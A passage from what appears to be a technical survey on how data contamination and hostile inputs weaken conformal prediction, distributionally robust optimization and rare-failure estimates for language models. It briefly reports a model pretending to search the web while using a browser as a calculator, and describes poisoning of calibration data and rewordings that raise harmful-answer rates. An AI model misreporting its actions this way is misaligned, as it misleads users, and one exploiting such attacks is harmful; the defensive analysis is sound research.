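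The coverage bound becomes vacuous only at ε = 1−α, where α/(1−ε) reaches 100%. At that contamination level, an adversary can set q to zero and shrink every interval to a single point. For 90% intervals, the breakdown point is therefore 10% for length and 90% for coverage. For 99% intervals, these become 1% and 99%, so raising the confidence level makes the coverage bound more robust to contamination but the interval length less robust.

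Correcting the level to protect coverage makes the length break down at a lower contamination fraction. At level α(1−ε), the length becomes unbounded when ε reaches α/(1+α), or 9.1% for α = 10%. Under replacement contamination, the corrected level is α−ε, so the length breaks down at α/2, or 5%. In the example, if the analyst uses the 950th smallest score to guard against 50 replacements, an adversary can make the interval arbitrarily long by replacing 50 scores with huge values instead of zeros.

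### Training and calibration data affect length differently

Zhang and colleagues compare the interval's length with the length it would have with unlimited clean data. They allow a share ε₁ of the n₁ training records and a share ε₂ of the n₂ calibration records to be bad. If ε₂ < α < ½, the difference in length is, up to constant factors, at most

L·(ε₁ + 1/√n₁) + (ε₂ + 1/√n₂) / ((1−ε₂)·r),

plus the error that the model would have after training on n₁ clean records.

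The training method has sensitivity L if replacing a share s of the training records changes any prediction by at most L·s. Every calibration error, and the error at any given rank, then also changes by at most L·s. For median regression with a penalty on large coefficients, L is at most B²/λ, where B is the largest length of an input vector and λ is the strength of the penalty. With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, L is at most 10, so 1% contamination of a large training set can change the interval's length by at most 0.2. Ordinary least squares has no finite L, because a single extreme record can move its predictions without limit.

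The second term depends on r, the lowest density of clean scores between the two extreme quantiles. Where scores are sparse, a small change in the quantile level changes q a lot. For Gaussian errors with α = 10% and ε₂ = 5%, the full formula gives an upper bound of about 0.78σ on the change in length with unlimited data. The true maximum is 0.59σ.

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier bound on the effect of calibration contamination. That bound depends on how far away the bad scores are and can be infinite even for a small ε. The bound of Zhang and colleagues holds for any bad scores as long as ε₂ is below α.

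They also prove a lower bound of the same order. In their hard case, the inputs carry no information and the outcome is an unknown constant plus noise. However the analyst estimates the constant, contamination can cause a length error of this order with at least some fixed probability. The result covers only ordinary split conformal prediction with absolute errors, so another calibration method might do better.

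The main simulation used 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration records, with a target coverage of 90%. Every bad record had the same input and an outcome of −80, far outside the clean range. The length error grew steadily with the share of bad training records. It rose sharply, as the theory predicts, when the share of bad calibration records approached 10%.

They also tried four milder kinds of calibration contamination on real data, such as shifted means and heavy-tailed noise. On records of abalone, a type of shellfish, the intervals generally got longer as contamination increased, and in several settings their length rose sharply near 10%. Below 10%, these kinds of contamination mostly had less effect than a point mass of very large errors.

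### When coverage rises and when it falls

Clarkson and colleagues show that clean coverage differs from the target by about ε times the average of F(q) − G(q). Coverage can fall below the target only if bad scores tend to be smaller than clean ones. If they tend to be larger, the only harm is longer intervals.

They tested this with a linear model, Gaussian noise and 20% contamination. The clean noise had a standard deviation of 1, and they varied the bad noise's standard deviation from 0 to 5. Coverage went from too low to too high when the bad noise's standard deviation was about 1. With unlimited data, bad noise of zero would lower coverage from 90% to 87.5%, while a standard deviation of 3 would raise it to 98.2% and make the interval 44% longer. That is far less harm than a worst-case adversary could do, because 20% contamination is twice the breakdown point for length, enough to make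 the intervals infinite.

Wrong labels in the calibration data usually raise a classifier's coverage. Clarkson and colleagues prove that coverage stays at or above the target if labeling errors depend only on the true class and the classifier tends to score the true class better than any other. A mislabeled calibration example then tends to have a worse score than a correctly labeled one, which raises q and enlarges the prediction sets. A poor classifier may not meet the second condition.

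An analyst who knows how often each class is mislabeled as each other class can make the sets smaller. Clarkson and colleagues propose a method, Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction, that uses these rates to estimate how much the wrong labels raised coverage, and lowers q accordingly. It subtracts a safety margin to allow for estimation error. In an experiment with five classes, they replaced 20% of the labels in the training and calibration data with random ones and aimed for 90% coverage. Across eight combinations of dataset and classifier, ordinary sets covered 95.1% to 98.9% of the clean labels and contained 2.7 to 3.5 classes on average. The corrected sets covered about 91.5% and contained 1.5 to 3.1. For one neural network, the average size fell from 2.7 classes to 1.5.

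An adversary who can choose which examples to mislabel does not have to respect the assumed rates.

### Voting on prediction sets

An adversary can change the prediction set for one patient while leaving average coverage intact. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) instead certifies that an adversary who adds, deletes or relabels a limited number of records cannot remove a class from a given set or add one to it. The method adapts the vote among separately trained models and uses it twice, first to combine the scores of models trained on separate parts of the training data, and then to combine prediction sets calibrated on separate parts of the calibration data.

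One defense against poisoned training and calibration data splits both into shards. It trains a model on each training shard and bases a class's score on the share of models that vote for it. It then computes a separate threshold from each calibration shard, which gives one prediction set per shard. The final set contains the classes that appear in enough of these sets. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar partition-and-vote defense against bounded poisoning, called EnCP, which Yang, Li and colleagues published in 2026.

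Suppose an analyst splits 900 calibration records into 100 shards of nine, the smallest size that works for α = 10%. Scholten and Günnemann's rule then includes a class only if it appears in at least 86 of the 100 sets. A class that appears in all 100 stays in after any 14 additions or deletions, or 1.6% of the calibration data. Adding a class that appears in none would take at least 86 changes. This 1.6% tolerance is far below the 10% at which an ordinary interval's length breaks down, but it applies to each individual prediction set and holds even if the adversary tampers with clean records.

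The method can fall short of its stated coverage even on clean data. Scholten and Günnemann state that the final set contains the truth with probability at least 1−α, and they report that coverage held in their image-classification experiments. But they choose the required number of votes as if the votes were independent. All the votes concern the same new example, so an unusual example is likely to lose many of them at once. With 100 shards of nine records, a direct calculation gives a coverage of about 81% on clean data, not 90%. With ten shards of 999 records it is about 89%, a shortfall that would be hard to notice in an experiment. Requiring fewer votes would restore the coverage but would also enlarge the sets and make it easier for an adversary to add a class.

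## A bound on deployment loss when some inputs are hostile

A model trained and calibrated on clean data can still receive hostile inputs in use. Suppose a company lets a language model handle refund requests, and the loss on each request is the money it wrongly pays out. On ordinary requests the average loss is €0.02, and the company has good reason to trust that figure. The model can pay at most €1,000 on one request. Let a fraction ε of the requests come from people who word them to cost the company as much as possible.

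The deployed model then faces the mixture P′ = (1−ε)P + εQ, where P describes ordinary requests and Q the hostile ones. Expected loss is an average over requests, so it splits in the same way:

expected loss under P′ = (1−ε) · (expected loss under P) + ε · (expected loss under Q).

The last average cannot exceed the largest possible loss, which gives

worst case = (1−ε) · mean loss + ε · largest loss.

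The adversary reaches this limit by sending only the most expensive request. With one hostile request in 1,000, the worst-case average loss is 0.999 × €0.02 + 0.001 × €1,000 = €1.02, about fifty times the clean average. Nearly all of this loss comes from the hostile requests, so making the model more accurate on ordinary requests would hardly reduce it. Capping automatic refunds at €50 would lower the worst case to €0.07.

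If the company can afford an average loss of €0.10, the threshold breakdown point is (0.10 − 0.02)/(1,000 − 0.02), or 0.008% of requests. The €50 cap raises it to 0.16%. Under the strict definition of breakdown, the bound becomes vacuous only at ε = 1, where it equals the largest loss.

Many common losses have no upper bound, including the squared error of a price forecast and the negative log-probability that a model assigns to the right answer. For any ε above zero, the adversary can then make the expected loss arbitrarily large by choosing inputs with large enough losses. Chen, Berrett and colleagues prove this in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026). The breakdown point of a guarantee on expected loss is therefore 1 if the loss has an upper bound and 0 if it does not.

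A guarantee about a quantile is more robust because it does not depend on the size of the largest losses. If the loss is below €5 on 99% of ordinary requests, and one request in 1,000 is hostile, then the loss is below €5 on at least 98.9% of all requests.

### Removing easy inputs

The mix of inputs can also get worse because easy ones disappear, as when customers with simple requests switch to a web form. The trimming neighborhood of P contains every distribution that results from discarding a share ε of P and rescaling the rest. In the worst case, the discarded inputs are those with the lowest losses, and the expected loss becomes the mean of the highest 1−ε share of clean losses. In finance, this mean is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For losses that are never negative, the CVaR is at most the clean mean divided by 1−ε, so it stays finite even if the loss has no ceiling.

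In the total variation ball, the adversary can both remove and add inputs. It does best by replacing the share ε with the lowest losses by the costliest input, which gives

worst case = (1−ε) · CVaR + ε · largest loss.

Chen and colleagues derive this known formula by combining the results for adding and removing.

Suppose the clean loss is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and ε is 10%. The table shows the worst expected loss for different ceilings on the loss of a hostile input.

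| Set of distributions | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 100 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean distribution only | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Trimming neighborhood | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Huber neighborhood | 5.95 | 14.95 | Infinite |
| Total variation ball | 6.4 | 15.4 | Infinite |

If hostile inputs are no worse than the worst ordinary ones, losing the easiest tenth of the inputs does slightly more harm than adding a tenth of hostile ones. If the maximum loss on hostile inputs is higher, adding them does more harm.

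The two neighborhoods differ in which way they limit the likelihood ratio p′(x)/p(x), the factor by which an input's probability changes. In Huber's model it has no upper limit, and it is infinite for an input that never occurs under P. The only restriction is the lower limit of 1−ε, because whenever that holds,

q(x) = (p′(x) − (1−ε)p(x)) / ε

is never negative and sums to 1, so it is a valid distribution of bad inputs. In the trimming neighborhood, the ratio is at most 1/(1−ε) and may fall to zero, so ordinary inputs can vanish but new ones cannot appear.

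### Divergence balls

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. The set is often a divergence ball around a reference distribution, and the choice of divergence determines whether distributions in the ball can give positive probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the reference. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the main options. Each divergence averages a penalty φ(s) over the reference distribution, where s is the factor by which an outcome's probability is multiplied. The penalty is s·log(s) − s + 1 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and (s−1)² for the (Pearson) chi-square divergence.

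An outcome that the reference never produces corresponds to an infinite s, so the penalty per unit of new probability is the limit of φ(s)/s as s grows. This limit is infinite for the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences, so distributions in a ball of any finite radius can only reweight outcomes that the reference already produces. The limit is finite for total variation, where φ(s) is ½|s−1|, and for the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which swaps the roles of the two distributions. But Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the DRO literature uses restricted balls, which exclude new outcomes whatever the divergence.

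The restriction matters most when the reference is a sample. Suppose the reference is a log of 3,000 tests in which a machine never failed. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around it has a failure rate of exactly zero, even though a machine with a true failure rate of 0.09% could plausibly have produced that log.

To compare the sets, take a failure with clean probability 0.1%. If one input in 1,000 is hostile, its probability can rise to

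0.999 × 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.1999%,

or about 0.2%. In a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.001, the highest possible failure probability q solves

q·log(q/0.001) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/0.999) = 0.001,

which gives about 0.27%. The Kullback–Leibler ball is thus the more pessimistic of the two for this failure. For a failure that never happens on clean inputs, the order reverses. Contamination can raise its probability to 0.1%, while the Kullback–Leibler ball keeps it at zero.

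| Clean failure probability | Huber, ε = 0.001 | Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.001 | Chi-square, radius 0.001 | Reverse Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 1.48% | 1.31% | 1.51% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.31% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.023% | 0.003% | 0.10% |
| 0 | 0.10% | 0 | 0 | 0.10% |

The number 0.001 means something different in each column, so the table does not show that one set is generally larger than another. A bigger radius would raise every figure in the Kullback–Leibler column except the zero. The reverse divergence behaves much more like contamination for rare failures. Its ball of radius r contains the whole Huber neighborhood when r = −log(1−ε), because p(x)/p′(x) never exceeds 1/(1−ε) in that neighborhood.

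The bounds for divergence balls and contamination also depend on different features of the loss. According to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), a small ball with a smooth divergence raises the worst-case loss in proportion to the standard deviation of the loss. For a Kullback–Leibler ball of small radius r, the increase is roughly √(2r) standard deviations. Under Huber contamination, the increase is exactly ε times the gap between the largest loss and the mean. An analyst can estimate the standard deviation from ordinary data, which may contain no example of the largest loss.

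### Many small movements or a few large ones

A Wasserstein ball limits how far inputs move rather than how much their probabilities change. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one into the other. In a ball of radius 0.01, every input can move by 0.01, or one input in 1,000 can move by 10 while the rest stay where they are. But one in 1,000 cannot move by 1,000, because the average movement would then be 1. Huber contamination allows such a move because it puts no limit on distance.

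If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst expected loss in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is at most the mean loss on clean inputs plus L·ρ. This bound stays finite even when the loss is unbounded, because reaching large losses requires moving inputs far, and ρ limits the average distance moved.

Neither the Wasserstein ball nor the contamination set is always the safer choice. A dirty camera lens alters every image slightly, which can cause many mistakes if a classifier has many inputs close to its decision boundary. A Wasserstein ball suits that problem better than a contamination fraction of 0.1%, because every image changes. The contamination set suits an attacker who sends a few carefully written refund requests, because everyone else's requests stay the same and the hostile ones need not resemble anything in the clean data.

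### A promise of no failures

A limit on average loss allows some failures. A developer might make a stricter promise, that a model will not fail even once in m uses. If the model fails on any input, an adversary who can find that input and submit it once breaks the promise. The promise therefore has a breakdown point of 1/m, like the sample mean of m observations.

In Huber's model the number of hostile inputs is random. If the model never fails on clean inputs and always fails on hostile ones, the chance of at least one failure in m independent uses is

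1 − (1−ε)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−εm).

At ε = 1/m this is about 63%. The table applies the formula to a service with a million uses a day.

| Hostile share | Hostile inputs per day | Chance of a failure in one day | Chance of a failure in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
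| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The hostile share has to be below about one in 20 million for a 95% chance of getting through a day without a failure, and below one in 7 billion for the same chance over a year. No realistic audit of incoming requests could show that the share is this low.

The guarantee is hard to meet even on clean inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. To show with 95% confidence that the clean failure rate is below one in 20 million, a developer would need about 60 million tests without a failure.

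A guarantee on the expected number of failures weakens more gradually. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates this number as the query volume times the failure probability. If a fraction ε of inputs is hostile, the worst case for m uses is m·((1−ε)p + ε), where p is the failure probability on clean inputs. With a million uses a day and one hostile input in 1,000, a failure with a clean probability of 0.1% can rise from 1,000 cases a day to about 2,000. A failure that never occurs on clean inputs can rise to 1,000 cases a day.

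These figures assume that every hostile input succeeds. If each one succeeds with probability at most s, the second term shrinks from ε to ε·s. But, as with poisoning, a failed attack in testing does not establish an upper limit on s.

### Estimating rare failures from ordinary samples

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate failure rates too low to measure by simple counting. They can make the clean term of the bound much more precise. Whether they provide any information about the hostile term depends on who chooses the inputs.

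Angell and colleagues estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. They build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations toward harmful answers, and sample from that version instead. They then weight each harmful answer by

(its probability under the real model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

An answer that the unsafe version gives 10,000 times as often as the real model therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This standard technique, importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it gave only its most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each query.

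Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study failures that fine-tuning has made rare, such as insecure code for comparing two secret tokens. They partly reverse the effect of the fine-tuning, then push further in the same direction until the failure is common enough to count. They use the probabilities of the sampled failures to calculate how fast the failure rate changes along that path, and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. The method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labeled outputs, and in 37 of 41 tests the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling effort to the partial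 answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

All three methods take the prompt, or the distribution of prompts, as given, but a small change in the prompt can matter more than their precision. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite each harmful query 25 times without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully was 0.000013% with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. If people sent the original wording a million times a day, Llama would give a harmful answer about once a week. If 1,000 of those queries used the worst rewording instead, it would give about 280 harmful answers a day.

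Other methods also consider the distribution of inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a random input from a specified distribution makes a particular token the model's top choice, when that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They warn that jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and other shifts in the inputs can make rare failures far more common.

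In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small evaluation to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query in a large deployment. For each test query, they estimate the probability Q that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. They found that −log₁₀ Q for the worst of n queries falls roughly as a power of n. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 elicits the behavior once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 elicits it once in 32,000. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to about 4.5, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. For the worst query in 100,000, the forecast is about 2.5, or once in 340 attempts.

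When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The test queries were attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances, so the method can be used on hostile inputs, provided that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They say real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and leave that case for later work. In Huber's model, the contaminating distribution Q can change completely after the evaluation.

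The most realistic source of inputs is past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, and for one model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model used a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

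Past traffic presumably contains some hostile conversations, so the forecasts cover old attacks at their past frequency, but not new ones. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages and recommends it as a complement to adversarial testing.

None of these methods bounds the loss from an adversary who chooses inputs after the estimate is complete. Suppose a developer uses one of them to show that the clean failure rate is 0.001%. If 0.1% of inputs are hostile, the worst-case failure rate is 0.101%. Reducing the clean rate to 0.0001% lowers the worst case only to 0.1001%. Once ε is much larger than the clean failure rate, the developer gains more by blocking hostile inputs or limiting the damage they can do than by reducing the clean rate further.

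### Keeping the worst case finite

For a loss without a ceiling, Chen and colleagues keep the worst case finite by restricting where the hostile inputs can lie. They learn a "bulk set", a bounded region that contains most of the clean data, and apply the contamination formula inside it:

(1−ε) · mean loss in the bulk + ε · largest loss in the bulk.

The procedure resembles conformal calibration.

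1. Split the clean data in two. Use the first part to define a score that measures how unusual a record is, such as its distance from the mean after allowing for the covariance.
2. Calculate the scores of the m records in the second part.
3. Choose the share γ of clean data that may lie outside the bulk, and the acceptable chance δ that the bulk is too small.
4. Set the cutoff at the 1 − γ + r quantile of the scores, where r = √(log(2/δ)/(2m)). The bulk set contains every possible record with a score up to the cutoff.

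The margin r allows for sampling error. With 3,000 records in the second part and γ = δ = 5%, r is 2.5%, so the cutoff is the 2,925th smallest score. The method needs at least 738 records in the second part for γ = 5%, and more than 18,000 for γ = 1%, so it cannot be used on many small datasets.

With this score the bulk is an ellipsoid, and the largest loss inside it often has a simple formula. For a linear loss a·x + b it is

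a·μ + b + t·√(aᵀΣa),

where μ and Σ are the estimated mean and covariance matrix and t is the cutoff. A standard solver can then find the model with the smallest worst case quickly.

The formula ignores hostile inputs outside the bulk, so it is not by itself a bound on deployment loss. Chen and colleagues prove such a bound by adding a term for everything outside and adjusting ε for errors in the estimated clean distribution. One version of the extra term is

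(root mean square loss at deployment) · √((1−ε)γ + ε·u),

where u is the share of hostile inputs that lie outside the bulk. With ε = 10% and γ = 5%, the square root is 0.21 if all the hostile inputs are inside and 0.38 if all are outside.

This bound is finite only if the root mean square loss at deployment is finite, and the adversary influences that quantity. If a share ε of inputs lies outside the bulk and each causes a loss of ℓ, the root mean square loss is at least √ε·ℓ. The extra term is then at least ε·ℓ, which again grows without limit as ℓ increases. The proof therefore replaces a ceiling on each loss with an assumption about the average squared loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a developer generally cannot check this assumption from training data. A developer who can refuse inputs outside the bulk could avoid the assumption, but would turn away up to 5% of clean inputs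 in this example. Refusing inputs works for refund requests, but a retailer cannot refuse an unusual level of demand.

### Choosing ε without seeing the hostile inputs

Clean training data contain no information about how many hostile inputs will arrive later. Chen and colleagues therefore treat ε as a setting that controls caution, and choose it by validation in two of their three experiments. A value chosen this way may give a good model, but a guarantee would need an upper limit on the actual share of hostile inputs, which validation does not provide.

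The first experiment, on simulated data, instead tried a range of values. A retailer orders five products before knowing demand, and pays 3 per unsold unit and 8 per unit of unmet demand. The training data had heavy tails but no contamination. In the test data, 0%, 10% or 20% of cases were sudden surges in demand. With surges, the bulk method achieved the best balance between average cost and its variability. The Kullback–Leibler methods came close at small radii, but increasing the radius from 5 to 10 changed nothing for one of them, because it could reweight only a finite number of scenarios. Without surges, a large ε made the bulk method too cautious.

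It was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds in total, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for the Kullback–Leibler methods and 23.5 seconds for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers.

The second experiment trained a linear model of Californian house prices on the eastern half of the data and tested it on the westernmost 20%. The researchers chose ε by repeatedly holding out a geographic block of the eastern data. The resulting model had an average test error of $107,000, compared with $123,000 for a Wasserstein method and $127,000 for ordinary training. Its worst 2% of errors averaged $239,000, compared with $277,000 for ordinary training.

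In the third experiment, the researchers classified online comments. They combined the bulk method with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-off group, and chose the settings by their worst-case results on validation data. The table shows accuracy over all comments and in the worst of 16 groups, which are defined by the identity mentioned in a comment and the comment's true label.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
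|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square ball | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| GroupDRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| GroupDRO with the bulk method | 82.8% | 51.6% |

GroupDRO did no better when it trained only on comments inside the bulk, so the improvement did not come from discarding unusual comments. The best result for the worst group is still barely above chance.

No adversary chose the test inputs in any of these experiments. The surges came from a fixed distribution, and the other two tests used natural differences between regions and groups. The experiments are good evidence that the method copes with such shifts, but they do not show how well it would perform against someone who knows the bulk set and looks for the input outside it that causes the largest loss.

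## A distributionally robust model trained on contaminated data

Developers use DRO to protect a model against changes in its inputs after training. If some training records are bad, this protection can backfire, because DRO gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss, which often include the bad records.

Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on every clean example and 100 on the 1% of training examples that are wrong. Its average loss is

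0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99.

To protect every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, a developer can instead minimize the CVaR, here the mean loss on the worst 5% of examples. For model A this is

(1% × 100 + 4% × 1) / 5% = 20.8.

The bad examples have 1% of the weight in the plain average and 20% in the CVaR. If the developer wanted to protect groups as small as 1%, the bad examples would have all the weight.

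This can change which model the developer chooses. Suppose model B has a loss of 10 on every example, clean or contaminated. A has the lower average loss, but B has the lower CVaR, even though B's loss on clean data is ten times A's.

Under additive contamination, the CVaR still gives a valid upper bound on each group's mean loss. A group that makes up a share α of the clean data makes up at least (1−ε)α of the contaminated data, so its mean loss is at most the mean of the worst (1−ε)α of losses in the contaminated data. For model A and groups of 5%, this bound is 21.0, while the true loss in every group is 1. Like any upper bound on expected loss, it has a breakdown point of zero if the loss is unbounded.

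In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) saw the problem in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Two kinds of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-off of four demographic groups, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly worse, but DRO again became much worse.

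The flipped labels are better evidence than the removals, because some of the 1,000 removed examples were probably correct but hard to predict. *Contextures* (2025), which describes the same experiment, says that the removed examples are "not 100% outliers".

### Before and after the decision

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the conflict by timing. In DRO, the analyst chooses a model θ and an adversary then changes the environment. The analyst therefore prepares for the worst distribution Q in some set around the data, which is a min-max problem:

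min over θ of max over Q of (expected loss of θ under Q).

In robust statistics, the adversary has already acted when the analyst sees the data. The analyst can try to undo the contamination by looking for a favorable distribution that could have been the clean one. This is a min-min problem:

min over θ of min over Q of (expected loss of θ under Q).

For example, take the values 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2,900, and estimate their center by minimizing the mean squared distance. Using all five values gives the mean, 582. An optimistic method that can drop any one value drops 2,900 and gives 2.35. A pessimistic method that guards against an adversary later deleting one value assumes the loss of the value closest to the estimate, and gives 727.

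An optimist can also move suspicious records instead of dropping them. In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) limit the total movement, measuring each move by, for instance, the square root of its distance. Moving one record by 100 units then counts as 10, while moving 100 records by one unit each counts as 100, so the method brings a few distant records a long way back. With the squared distance, the totals would be 10,000 and 100, and the method would shift all the records slightly. On option prices, the square-root kind of measure reduced the average percentage error by 6.3% compared with standard methods.

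The division by timing is useful, but it does not determine which method to use. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) confirms that min-max over a total variation ball magnifies outliers if the ball may contain any distribution. But if the analyst allows only well-behaved distributions, min-max gives the best possible estimator against contamination when data are unlimited. In the example, the pessimist could consider only the distributions that differ from the sample in at most a fifth of their mass and have a standard deviation of at most 1. These distributions can give the value 2,900 only a tiny probability, so the pessimist's estimate falls from 727 to about 2.35, the same as the optimist's.

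The optimistic approach needs such a restriction too. Blanchet and colleagues cite a min-min estimator of the mean as optimal, but it is restricted to "resilient" distributions, whose means barely change when a small share of the mass is removed. For estimating a mean, the analyst's assumptions about the clean data matter more than the choice between optimism and pessimism.

*A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021) finds that optimistic solutions, which optimize for the best case, are more sensitive to worst-case changes in the inputs after training than solutions that minimize the plain average. But ordinary DRO, which is pessimistic, may fail when the training data contain outliers and the mix of groups also changes, according to *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026).

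### Discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called DORO. At each training step, it

1. computes the loss on every example in a batch,
2. discards the share ε with the highest losses,
3. computes the DRO loss on the rest, and
4. adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes such discarding as an extra "optimistic" layer inside DRO. With ε = 1%, the CVaR of model A falls from 20.8 to 1, and the developer correctly prefers A to B. With ε = 0.5%, half of the bad examples remain, so A's CVaR falls only to 10.9 and the developer again prefers B.

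In theory, the model that exactly minimizes the DORO loss has a CVaR on clean data within order √ε of the best possible if the loss has a bounded second moment. If the fourth moment is also bounded, the gap shrinks to order ε^(3/4). Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in general.

Their limit on the worst group's loss is much weaker. It is the larger of three times the DORO loss and

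(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1−ε)),

where σ bounds the root mean square loss of every candidate model. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ may be as high as 1. With groups of 5%, the limit is then vacuous at a contamination fraction of just 0.03%. The ordinary CVaR does better here. If a model errs only on the bad examples and these make up 1% of the data, the CVaR limits every group's error to about 20%.

The method still worked fairly well in practice. The table shows worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and online comments.

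| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with discarding | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square ball | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square ball with discarding | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the margins of error on the two larger datasets are about 1.5 to 4.4 percentage points. The researchers also used group labels in the validation data to pick the final model. They tried several ways of choosing without these labels and found none satisfactory.

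On CelebA, discarding 0.5% of the examples gave the best results for the worst group, and Zhai and colleagues guess that this is close to the true share of noise. If so, noise could account for more than 60% of the highest 0.8% of losses, and the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data. This may be why the method worked best when it averaged over the highest 25% of losses, far more than the smallest group would require.

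Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that the theory covers the exact minimizer, but nobody has proved that the algorithm finds it. They give a counterexample based on estimating a mean. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, a cluster of bad records shifts the sample mean by 1. The bad records are then 99 from the sample mean and most clean ones are about 100 from it, so discarding the most distant 1% removes only clean records. Repeating this step leaves the error at about 1, whereas the filter for high-dimensional averages would find the bad records.

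### An outlier-robust Wasserstein ball

Outliers can make an ordinary Wasserstein ball too large. If 1% of the records lie 1,000 units from where they should be, the ball may need a radius of 10 to contain the clean distribution, and a ball that large also lets every input move by 10 units. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023) proposed a distance that first leaves out a share ε of the mass, chosen to make the remaining distance as small as possible.

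Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, built a min-max method on this idea. In their model, an adversary first moves the clean data by an average distance of at most ρ, then arbitrarily corrupts a share ε of it. The analyst minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions that could have been the clean one and satisfy a moment condition, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. The adversary acts entirely before the decision, so under Blanchet and colleagues' division this problem would call for a min-min method.

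The method's objective is a CVaR that leaves out the share ε of records with the lowest losses and keeps those with the highest. The moment condition protects against contamination by limiting how much mass the worst-case distribution can place far from the center.

If the loss of the best model changes by at most L per unit of distance, the chosen model's expected loss on clean data exceeds the best by at most the order of

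L · (ρ + √(dε)).

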